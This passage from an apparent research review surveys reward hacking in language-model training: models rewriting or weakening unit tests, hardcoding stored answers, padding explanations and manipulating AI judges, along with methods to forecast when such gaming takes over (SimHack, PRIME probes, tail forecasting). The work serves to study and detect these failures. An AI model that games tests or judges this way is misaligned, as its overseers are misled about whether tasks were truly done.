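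Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models from several companies. They found about 40 gamed answers in the easier half and 460 in the harder half, though GPT-5 nano alone produced almost three quarters of the total. With GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, apparently because more thinking gave the model more opportunity to find the shortcut.

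The researchers describe gaming as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. None of the models trained in other ways gamed the puzzles, but two Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards didn't either. A version of the larger Olmo model with longer reinforcement learning gave 13 gamed answers, while its predecessor gave none. This is some evidence that gaming can appear late in training.

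### True reward at every step

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a computer can calculate the exact true reward of every output. An access-control program allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool involved. The model being trained must explain a decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the computer can work out the right answer for each. An explanation scores highly if it names the relevant features and no others.

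A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps against the exact reward and against several flawed verifiers. In two runs with the exact reward, average true reward on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.84 and 0.91. Training against the flawed verifiers produced four patterns.

| Pattern | Example of a flawed verifier | Final true reward | Sign during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | doesn't penalize irrelevant features | 0.67 and 0.64 | the policy names more and more features |
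| Starvation | checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.71 | 137 of 150 steps teach nothing |
| Dilution | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68 and 0.65 | the verifier underrates the policy |
| No harm | lacks one of the access rules | 0.88 and 0.84 | true reward rises as with the exact verifier |

Padding counts as gaming, but random misreading does not. In the first padding run, the verifier's score ended at 0.94 although the true reward had fallen to 0.67. With random misreading at a higher rate of 30%, true reward fell just as far, to 0.64, without any gaming. A drop in true reward is therefore not enough to identify gaming, and researchers also have to look at what the policy is doing.

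Much of the harm from padding was missed improvement. The two padding runs ended on average 0.22 below the runs with the exact reward, but only 0.08 below their own starting point. A study that compared the policy only with its starting point would have found about a third of the loss.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The four patterns recurred, but padding now led to a shortfall of between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with the exact reward, and the shortfall exceeded two standard errors in only seven of ten runs. Changing the number of trained parameters or the numerical precision did not explain the difference. More initial fine-tuning of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, raised the shortfall from 0.02 to 0.09, which suggests that a policy must be fairly competent before it can exploit this flaw.

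The researchers could partly predict the pattern by testing each verifier before training. They measured how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to overrate or underrate them. The padding-prone verifier preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and tended to overrate. The verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance. In the original experiment, after accounting for how many steps produced any learning, verifiers that overrated outputs did 2.3 times as much damage for a given rate of ranking errors. The difference was in the same direction in the repeat experiment, but its size was too uncertain to confirm.

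### A plateau that longer training did not move

A gaming rate that seems to level off below 100% could still be rising too slowly to notice. Wong and colleagues tested this by doubling the length of training. Their coding experiment resembles Wu and Tang's, with the same rewards and number of outputs per step, but uses Qwen3-4B and ten seeds. The results here are from the runs without monitoring for gaming.

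The untrained model solved the standard problems 20% of the time. When trained on them, it began gaming within 400 steps in all ten runs. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it did so in only six of ten runs. Gaming also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier set, though this figure appears to include runs with monitoring.

The researchers then continued all ten runs on the easier set to 800 steps. For each seed, the gaming rate on test problems and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The results had therefore plateaued by step 400, at least through step 800.

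This plateau is in the share of runs, not the share of outputs. Gaming developed in only six of the ten runs, so the average over all ten would level off at an intermediate rate even if no single run did. Averages can also hide sudden changes, because if several runs jump to a high gaming rate at different steps, their average rises gradually.

With only ten seeds, these results are uncertain. If easier problems had no effect, a difference as large as six runs against ten would occur by chance about 9% of the time. If each of the four honest runs had a 50% chance of starting to game between steps 400 and 800, all four would have stayed honest about 6% of the time.

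### What separates the curves

The table lists examples of each shape. "Rule for onset" means how the researchers decided that gaming had begun.

| Shape | Model and task | Steps | Rule for onset | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | *Countdown-Code*: Qwen2.5-7B after 1.2% gamed demonstrations, arithmetic | a few hundred | no threshold | 85–96% of outputs |
| Late rise | Helff and colleagues: Olmo-3-7B, logic puzzles | 500 | the two scores diverge | gap of 3.5 out of 10, still growing |
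| Rebound | Wu and Tang: Phi-4-mini, medium and hard LeetCode | 200 | approximate phases | 99.9% of outputs |
| Rebound | Wu and Tang: Llama-3.2-3B, same problems | 200 | approximate phases | 78.9% of outputs |
| Plateau | *Countdown-Code*: Qwen2.5-3B after 5% gamed demonstrations, arithmetic | a few hundred | no threshold | about 19% of outputs |
| Plateau across runs | Wong and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, easier LeetCode | 800 | gamed outputs outnumber correct ones | 60% of runs |
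| No gaming | *Countdown-Code*: Llama-3.1-8B after 1.2% gamed demonstrations, arithmetic | a few hundred | no threshold | near 0% of outputs |

Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation for the differences, because two groups varied it directly. It also fits GRPO, the training algorithm in both studies, which reinforces an accepted output most strongly when few others in its group are accepted. On easier problems, more correct outputs are accepted alongside a gamed one, so the gamed one is reinforced less. The effect depends on how difficult the problems are for the particular policy. The same easier problems prevented gaming by Phi-4-mini but not by Llama-3.2-3B.

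The curves also depend on how easily a policy finds the flaw. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step and needed only a better method. After gamed demonstrations, gaming rose within about 100 steps, while Olmo took about 250 steps to find the flaw in the logic verifier. These step counts aren't exactly comparable because the experiments differ in learning rate and other settings. Models also differ within one environment. Only two of the eight in *Countdown-Code* discovered gaming without demonstrations.

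Whether gaming develops in a run at all can depend on chance. All five seeds in Wu and Tang's main experiment had the same outcome, but the ten on Wong and colleagues' easier problems did not. If gaming develops in 60% of runs, it will appear in all three runs of an experiment 22% of the time and in none of them 6% of the time. A single run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

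## Predicting the peak from small budgets

In all the experiments described so far, researchers found the point of failure by optimizing until true quality fell or gaming spread, then looking back for where the problem began. A developer with a graded proxy, such as a reward model, would rather predict the peak from gold scores at a few small budgets.

### The test at n = 60,000

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that predicting from small budgets can work. They chose their best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared the new gold scores with curves fitted only to the old range. They report that the predictions were accurate and call this a "true advance prediction" because they had chosen the formula before they collected the new data.

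The extrapolation is short when measured in d. Increasing n by a factor of 60 raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, and the formula is a simple function of d.

Continuing a visible decline is much easier than predicting one, so it also matters which curves had already peaked by n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues don't discuss this in their text, and they give no error figures. Under their formula, a curve peaks before n = 1,000 if β is more than about 0.21 times α. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the curves for the smallest proxies had probably peaked within the fitted range, and those for the largest were the better test of whether the formula could predict a decline.

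The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. Gao and colleagues also fitted that formula, R = d(α − β log d), to data from low KL distances alone and extended it to higher ones. But they had chosen the formula after seeing the complete curves, and had rejected an alternative partly because it extrapolated badly. The data at high KL distances that they used to test the formula had therefore already helped them select it.

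### Two curves that start alike

Measurements at small budgets give little evidence about a later fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula is d − 0.2d², which rises and then falls. The curve 2.5(1 − exp(−d/2.5)) has the same slope and curvature at d = 0, but it rises towards a plateau at 2.5 and never falls.

| n | d | Curve that falls | Curve that levels off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
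| about 2 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.453 | 0.003 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.024 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.200 | 1.377 | 0.177 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.250 | 1.580 | 0.330 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.162 | 1.794 | 0.632 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 | 2.162 | 2.162 |

At n = 6, the curves differ by 0.024, or about a fortieth of a standard deviation of the gold score. By d = 5, one curve has lost all of its gain while the other is close to its maximum.

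The two curves are even harder to tell apart when a researcher doesn't know α and β and adjusts them to fit the data. Suppose the true curve is the one that levels off, and someone fits the best-of-n formula to it by least squares between d = 0 and d = 1. The fit gives α = 0.99 and β = 0.168 and stays within 0.002 of the true curve over that range. It predicts a peak at about n = 16,000, although the true curve has no peak.

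The same exercise shows how precise the test at n = 60,000 had to be. If the true curve levelled off in this way, the best-of-n formula fitted to data up to n = 1,000 would be only about 0.1 too low at n = 60,000. A visible downturn by then would rule out a plateau, but if the curve were still rising, only accurate measurements could rule one out.

Even with the whole hump in view, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't separate the parabola from the logarithmic formula.

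### How precise a forecast needs to be

Suppose the best-of-n formula is exactly right and only β is uncertain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at n = 1,400. Overestimating β by 20% moves the predicted peak to about 210, and underestimating it by 20% moves it to about 47,000.

These errors do little harm to quality because the peak is broad. Stopping at n = 210 loses 3% of the maximum gain, and continuing to n = 47,000 loses 6% and takes 34 times as many samples as stopping at the peak. Errors do more harm in reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, underestimating β by 20% moves the predicted peak from 7.4 nats to 20, and training that far would lose 18% of the maximum gain.

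Suppose a researcher forecasts the peak by measuring the average gold score at two budgets and solving for α and β. The gold scores of the kept responses have a standard deviation of about 1, so with P prompts and one kept response per prompt, each average has a standard error of about 1/√P. The table shows how many prompts the researcher would need for the forecast to have a standard error of a factor of two in n, so that it would usually fall between 700 and 2,800.

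| Budgets measured | Prompts needed at each budget |
|---|---|
| n ≈ 2 and 6 | 110,000 |
| n ≈ 6 and 150 | 4,200 |
| n ≈ 12 and 1,400 | 1,300 |

The last row, which includes a measurement at the peak, needs about twice as many samples from the policy as the first row but only about an eightieth as many gold labels. If the gold labels come from people, forecasting from very small budgets costs more overall than including that measurement.

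Researchers can reduce the noise by drawing many responses per prompt and subtracting each prompt's starting average. If this halved the standard deviation, they would need a quarter as many prompts. With that reduction and the 128 prompts in Aouad and colleagues' evaluation, a forecast from n = 6 and n = 150 would still range from about 220 to 12,000.

All these figures depend on the formula being correct. Using more prompts reduces the error in α and β but not the error from choosing the wrong formula, so a forecast should also give the peak, if any, under at least one other formula.

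A developer who can collect gold labels along the way may not need a long-range forecast. They can increase the budget in stages and stop once the gold score clearly falls, which works well for a broad peak. Going ten times past n = 1,400 would lose about 3% of the gain. A forecast is more valuable when quality drops suddenly or when the outputs past the peak are dangerous to produce, but a smooth formula does little to predict a sudden drop.

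### Using other sweeps

A developer could predict β from sweeps with other reward models instead of estimating it from small budgets. Gao and colleagues suggest this because α and β changed smoothly with reward model size. Suppose β was 0.30 for a proxy with 30 million parameters and 0.25 for one with 300 million. Extending the trend gives 0.20 for 3 billion and, if α is 1, a peak at n = 1,400. If the true β is 0.22, the peak is at about 480 instead, and if it is 0.18, the peak is at about 6,100. Gao and colleagues plot the peak heights that the formula gives for different sizes, but they don't report testing a prediction of a proxy's curve made without that proxy's data.

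Aouad and colleagues come close to forecasting the peak with their rule that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But they found each peak from a completed sweep rather than predicting it.

Their experiment could test the rule's prediction for the location of the peak only if the peaks occurred at small enough n. The largest dataset had 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest, so the rule predicts that its best n should also be about 500 times larger. Both peaks would fall within the tested range, which ended at n = 8,192, only if the smallest dataset's peak was at n = 16 or lower. If a curve was still rising at n = 8,192, its recorded peak is just the largest n they tried.

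*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* calls its fits descriptive and takes its peaks from completed runs. The HedgeTune algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* doesn't predict the peak from small budgets either, because it needs true scores for responses ranked near the peak.

### Breaks that small budgets don't reveal

More flexible formulas can describe sudden changes but can't necessarily predict them. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula made of several power laws joined at "breaks", where the slope changes. The formula can represent curves that rise and fall, and it extrapolated better than four older formulas on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks.

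Each break multiplies part of the curve by

(1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f))^(−cf)

where x is the quantity being increased, x₁ is the location of the break, c is the change in slope, and a smaller f means a sharper break. With c = 1, a gradual break with f = 1 already changes this part of the curve by 33% halfway to x₁. A sharp one with f = 0.1 changes it by only 0.01% at the same point, too little to detect in any realistic experiment.

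Caballero and colleagues encountered this limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples, well past the point where improvement sped up, even though each point on the curve averaged more than 1,000 training runs.

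In overoptimization, a sharp break could come from a strategy too rare to matter at small budgets. Suppose one response in 100,000 uses a trick that always gets the highest proxy score and lowers the gold score by 2 points whenever best-of-n keeps it. The trick lowers the average gold score by 0.003 at n = 150 and by 0.02 at n = 1,000, but by 0.9 at n = 60,000. A curve fitted to results up to n = 1,000 would not predict the larger drop. The formula's success up to n = 60,000 suggests that Gao and colleagues' policy had no trick of this kind common enough to matter in that range, but it doesn't rule out rarer tricks or similar tricks in other models.

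Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it can make a rare strategy common once the policy finds it. The logic-puzzle policy trained by Helff and colleagues showed no visible gap between its two scores for about 250 steps. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in behaviour as they made their agents larger, so results from a small policy may not predict what a larger one will do.

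Gao and colleagues are most cautious about extrapolating their scaling laws to policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, but warn that more capable systems might, and that manipulation may come with "phase changes" that break the trends. Values of α and β estimated before a policy starts manipulating its proxy can't be used to predict when it will start.

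Manipulation can also hide the peak. In the study by Liu and colleagues, policies used the same invented rules to manipulate both the training judge and the gold judge, so both scores kept rising. A forecast based on those gold scores would have looked accurate at every stage.

### Modelling the tail directly

Most of these difficulties arise because ordinary responses reveal little about the rare ones that decide the outcome at large budgets. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem: predicting whether a model that behaved well on a few hundred or thousand test queries will misbehave on at least one of a much larger number after release. It does this by modelling only the extremes of the data.

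Their method has four steps.

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below 1% and still be informative.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one query in 100,000.

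The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Jones and colleagues assume that the top scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the theory's standard forms, so the highest score rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if that amount is 1 and the worst query in 100 has a score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.06%, the probability would be 7% for the worst query in 1,000, 37% for the worst in 10,000, and 69% for the worst in 100,000.

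They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, so it extrapolated from typical queries.

| Forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, all scores |
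|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a probability threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50. Even so, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance.

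The researchers also tested whether the forecasts could help them choose the model that would find the most effective harmful query for a given cost. The options were a cheap model that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

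The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if users adapt their requests to the model. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and a small test set may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for larger deployments but haven't shown that it does.

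A similar method could help forecast a fall under best-of-n, where the policy doesn't change. If developers know of an output that the proxy overrates, they can estimate its probability p on each prompt and calculate the chance that it appears among n samples as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the trick described earlier, that chance would be 1% at n = 1,000 and 45% at n = 60,000. This calculation assumes that p is fixed, but in reinforcement learning every update changes it.

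The developers would also have to know which outputs to look for. Extreme value theory can predict the highest proxy score among a million responses, but the peak depends on how good the responses with such scores are. Measuring that requires gold labels for responses from that part of the tail.

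## Forecasting the step at which gaming takes over

In reinforcement learning, a forecast of when gaming will take over depends on how common gaming is at the start and how fast it grows. Extending a fitted curve rarely helps when the takeover is sudden, so researchers have tried to forecast it from what they know before the run or from other signs in the run's early steps.

### The gaming rate before training

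The simplest predictor is the initial gaming rate. If training multiplies the odds of a gamed output by the same factor at every step, each halving of the initial odds delays the takeover by the same number of steps.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests this predictor on flaws planted in the reward. Its author, Jessica Li, had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. She tried six words, with up to 100 training steps for each.

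| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer to reach 50%, but a constant growth rate fits only the more common words. The odds for "forgotten" and "midnight" grew by about 25% per step. At that rate, "ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday" would have reached 50% after 24, 25 and 28 steps. "Ocean" and "copper" took almost twice as long, and "Tuesday" was still at 47.7% after 100 steps.

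A likely reason is that training can't reinforce a word that the policy hasn't sampled. At the initial rates, a batch of 128 stories has an 87% chance of containing "midnight" but only an 18% chance of containing "Tuesday". The rates of the rarest words are also imprecise. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once. Its true rate could then be from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

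Prime Intellect concludes that no trick is rare enough to be safe. The experiment supports this only for tricks that a run has a fair chance of sampling. A trick that appears in one in a million stories would have about a 1% chance of appearing in such a run's 12,800 stories, unless training made it more likely for some other reason.

Even with the same initial rate, the onset can vary by a factor of two. In another experiment, the policy wrote short texts that had to meet several stated requirements, with a hidden reward for the word "silver". Li kept the prompt the same but changed how the requirements counted towards the reward. When the policy had to meet all of them, which it almost never did, "silver" reached 50% at step 38. When only the easiest requirement counted, which the policy already met, "silver" reached 50% at step 47. With partial credit for seven requirements, which left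 room for steady improvement, it did so at step 77. Each condition has only one measured onset, so chance may explain some of the differences, but they fit the finding that policies game more when the stated task offers little reward.

*SimHack* gives a more direct counterexample from coding tasks, where a policy with a higher initial gaming rate took substantially longer to reach 50%. Changing the learning rate, the prompt order or the number of outputs per prompt also changed when gaming began, even with the same initial policy.

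### Rates too low to count

Some ways of gaming a score are so rare at first that ordinary sampling can't measure their rate. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads to gaming, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The text came from a "donor", a copy of the model trained on gamed solutions without any reasoning.

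Suppose the model itself writes a certain opening once in 100,000 attempts and games the test half the time after it. This opening then contributes 1 in 200,000 to the estimated gaming rate, even if the donor writes it far more often. The estimate is right on average, but it is usually too low because the donor misses the openings that contribute most to the rate.

In a test with a 20-billion-parameter model, the first estimate was about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. At an early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 gamed outputs had no words about exploiting or cheating in their reasoning. This suggests that the first estimate was too low because the donor's openings led to deliberate gaming, while the model mostly gamed the tests by accident.

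The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first two or three checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated six cases in which gaming later exceeded 10% from ten in which it didn't. However, most of the ten came from models that had never trained on gamed solutions, which made the two groups easy to tell apart. EleutherAI also used supervised training on examples, so the method still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning, the setting it is meant for.

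### Simulating a run before it starts

*SimHack*, by researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, models the growth of gaming as well as its starting point. It forecasts the onset of gaming, defined here as a gaming rate of 50%, for a training *recipe*, which consists of an initial policy, an order of prompts and settings such as the learning rate. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct output, a gamed output and any other output. A forecast has five steps.

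1. Sample outputs from the initial policy to estimate the three probabilities for every prompt.
2. Select the prompts that the recipe would use at the current training step, and draw simulated outputs for them.
3. Compare the reward of each output with those of other outputs to the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Use these comparisons to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not selected at this step.
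5. Repeat the second to fourth steps until the end of the run, then simulate the whole run many times to obtain a distribution of onsets.

The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the change since the start in the log-odds of a gamed output against an "other" output. Leaving out some smoothing, the simulator replaces Δ with

Δ + η(AΔ + b)

where η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the change so far, and b adds a new push. Correct outputs have their own Δ. For example, a prompt might start with 4% correct, 1% gamed and 95% other outputs. If Δ for gaming rises to 5 and nothing else changes, gaming reaches 60%.

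A and b depend on the simulated outputs and on numbers fitted for each prompt, which describe how strongly learning on that prompt affects the other prompts and how strongly they affect it. This captures how a shared shortcut spreads, which Li and colleagues studied with multiplication problems. The researchers fit these numbers to completed training runs, called reference runs, by maximizing the probability of the behaviour observed at each step.

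### How accurate the simulated onsets were

The researchers collected 325 runs with 33 recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each coding task had one of two flaws. In one set of tasks, the policy could write its own version of the test function, and in the other it could pass by memorizing the examples in the prompt.

The main test used only the first flaw. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with one recipe, then used it to forecast the onset for eight recipes with the 4B model. For comparison, they forecast each onset from five real runs of the target recipe. They checked both forecasts against five other real runs.

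| Forecast based on | Average error in the median onset | Weighted error for early onsets | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |
| five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |

The third column scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and it penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack had almost no advantage on this measure, which matters most to a cautious developer.

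One recipe, which used a lower learning rate, made both methods look better than they were because both had an error of exactly zero on it. The researchers assign the final step to any run that never reaches 50%, so we would expect a perfect match if gaming didn't take over within the run. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack's error of 11.3% is less than half the 23.5% average difference between the medians of two sets of five real runs, which differ by chance because onsets vary between runs of the same recipe. If this variation is roughly normal, even a forecaster who knew the true median would miss the median of five runs by about 17% on average (23.5% divided by √2), so SimHack's lower error probably involves some luck. The test supports the claim that SimHack's own error is small compared with the variation between runs, but it can't show how small.

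The forecasts also save computing time. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, whereas five real runs for each of the eight recipes would take almost 2,000. SimHack needs additional computation to estimate the initial probabilities, though. The researchers sampled 1,024 outputs for each of 992 prompts, about a million in total. That is roughly 20 times as many as an average training run of the 4B model generates at the standard settings, but the estimate can be reused for every recipe with the same initial policy.

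SimHack can forecast a recipe only if its prompts come from the same pool as those in the reference runs, because a new prompt has no fitted numbers. It also needs a known flaw, a detector that labels gamed outputs reliably, and reference runs in which gaming appeared. For the memorization flaw, the researchers fitted a separate simulator to five small-model runs, so the results don't show that a simulator fitted to one flaw works for another. The results also don't cover other model families.

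The gaming label is also broad, since it includes failed attempts to weaken the tests and correct solutions that come with weakened tests. So fewer than half of the outputs may be earning undeserved reward at the forecast onset.

### Changing the recipe to delay gaming

Drawing more outputs per prompt can make gaming take over earlier. If one output in 1,000 is gamed, a training step with 16 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt has a 23% chance of including at least one gamed output. With 64 outputs per prompt, the chance is 64%. Increasing n in best-of-n raises the chance in the same way, but in training the policy also learns from the outputs.

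The order of the prompts also affects when gaming begins. Developers often start with easy problems, but in the *SimHack* experiments the onset came earlier with this order than with many alternatives. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates the difficult problems late in training, when few correct outputs compete with the gamed ones. Wu and Tang found the same kind of competition when they limited how many correct outputs could contribute to learning.

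The researchers used the simulator to choose four promising orders from a set they had designed by hand, then ran real training with them. Gaming set in 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders. The new orders also gave a 4.7% relative gain in the share of correct outputs without gaming, measured before the onset. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79.

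The paper describes this as training for 96.6% longer without hacking, but the gaming rate can be anywhere below 50% before the onset. A developer who wants to stop at 5% would need forecasts for that threshold. The simpler orders also include the easy-first order, so the delay relative to a random order may differ from 96.6%. The flaw remains, so a long enough run may still reach the onset.

The simulator can also rank prompts by how strongly gaming on each one encourages gaming on the others. In one high-ranked prompt, the task is to count the ways a grid can be coloured. The gamed program returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. Such programs were rarer than ordinary wrong ones at first, but they eventually dominated training. Inspecting high-ranked prompts before a run seems sensible, though the 96.6% figure comes from reordering prompts, not removing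 them.

### Whether a flaw goes together with good work

Some predictors use the start of the run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a preference in an AI judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. They tested four preferences on two tasks, with one run for each combination. The policy learned to exploit the preference in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

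They then compared the odds of finding the rewarded feature in good responses with the odds in poor ones over the first 60 steps, before any onset. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses. The two runs with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, had onsets at steps 478 and 460. The three with ratios above 0.9 had onsets between steps 68 and 116.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature by accident when it often appears in good responses. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83, but with only six runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The analysis also leaves out the two runs without gaming, where the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to find. The ratio might therefore help rank known flaws, but it can't replace the initial gaming rate.

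### Asking the policy about gamed solutions

The current gaming rate can mislead during a run. In the rebound that Wu and Tang observed, it fell shortly before gaming took over. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look instead at what the policy understands about its tests. They call this PRIME, after the paper's title. (It has no connection with the company Prime Intellect.)

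They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete test suite with three known flaws. One of them let the policy return an object that claims to equal any expected answer. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the same collection of gamed solutions and asked three questions:

- Does this solution really solve the task?
- Would a limited test accept it?
- Is there a specific way in which it could pass the test without solving the task?

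Two AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 5. The *probe score* is the share of gamed solutions for which all three answers rate at least 4. The policy answers without access to test results or rewards.

The ratings for the three questions passed 0.25 in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained gaming, which the researchers define as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. On the average trajectory, the probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained gaming began. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. They report the same ordering for nearby thresholds, but the length of the warning depends on the threshold.

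They also tested whether the score helps predict later gaming beyond what the current gaming rate predicts. The table shows the average gaming rate 20 steps later for 200 checkpoints from before the onset.

| Gaming rate now | Low probe score | Middle probe score | High probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| middle range | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

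Checkpoints with little gaming and a high probe score later gamed more than checkpoints that already had much more gaming but a low score. This is good evidence that the current rate of gaming is not enough on its own to forecast later gaming, but the comparison doesn't hold the training step fixed. Gaming and the probe score both rise during training, so among checkpoints with little gaming, those with a high score are probably also the latest. A developer who has seen earlier runs of the same recipe might forecast nearly as well from the step number as from the probe score.

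A high probe score also doesn't mean that gaming will follow if the tests improve. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the policy to the complete tests. Its gaming rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its probe score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained gaming returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 from the start of training. The score therefore seems to measure the policy's ability to exploit a flaw, but doing so raises the reward only while the tests are flawed.

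The relationship also varies between models. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended with the highest score, 0.82, but gamed 48% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 and gamed 65% of the time. A threshold set using one model may therefore give a warning too early or too late for another.

Measurements of the policy's internal activations gave slightly earlier signs, at about steps 22, 43 and 96 for the three questions. But some internal signals give no advance warning. Wu and Tang found an activation pattern for taking shortcuts that separated gamed outputs from others very well, but its average rose along with the gaming rate, so it detects gaming already under way.

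### Flaws that nobody has found

SimHack can't simulate a trick that its detector doesn't label, and the PRIME probes use solutions that exploit known flaws. There is some evidence that signals carry over between flaws. When Beigi and colleagues built their activation measures without one kind of exploit, the measures still ranked a high-rated example above a low-rated one 81% to 86% of the time. But they already knew about that kind of exploit, and it came from the same programming tasks.

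If a developer fixes the known flaws, the policy may start exploiting another. In further runs, Beigi and colleagues repaired two of the three flaws. The policy shifted to the remaining flaw, which accounted for 85% to 91% of gamed outputs within 60 steps. The probes gave 12 to 17 steps of warning, because the policy's answers about that flaw improved before it began exploiting the flaw more often. This warning was possible only because the researchers already had examples of the flaw to ask about.
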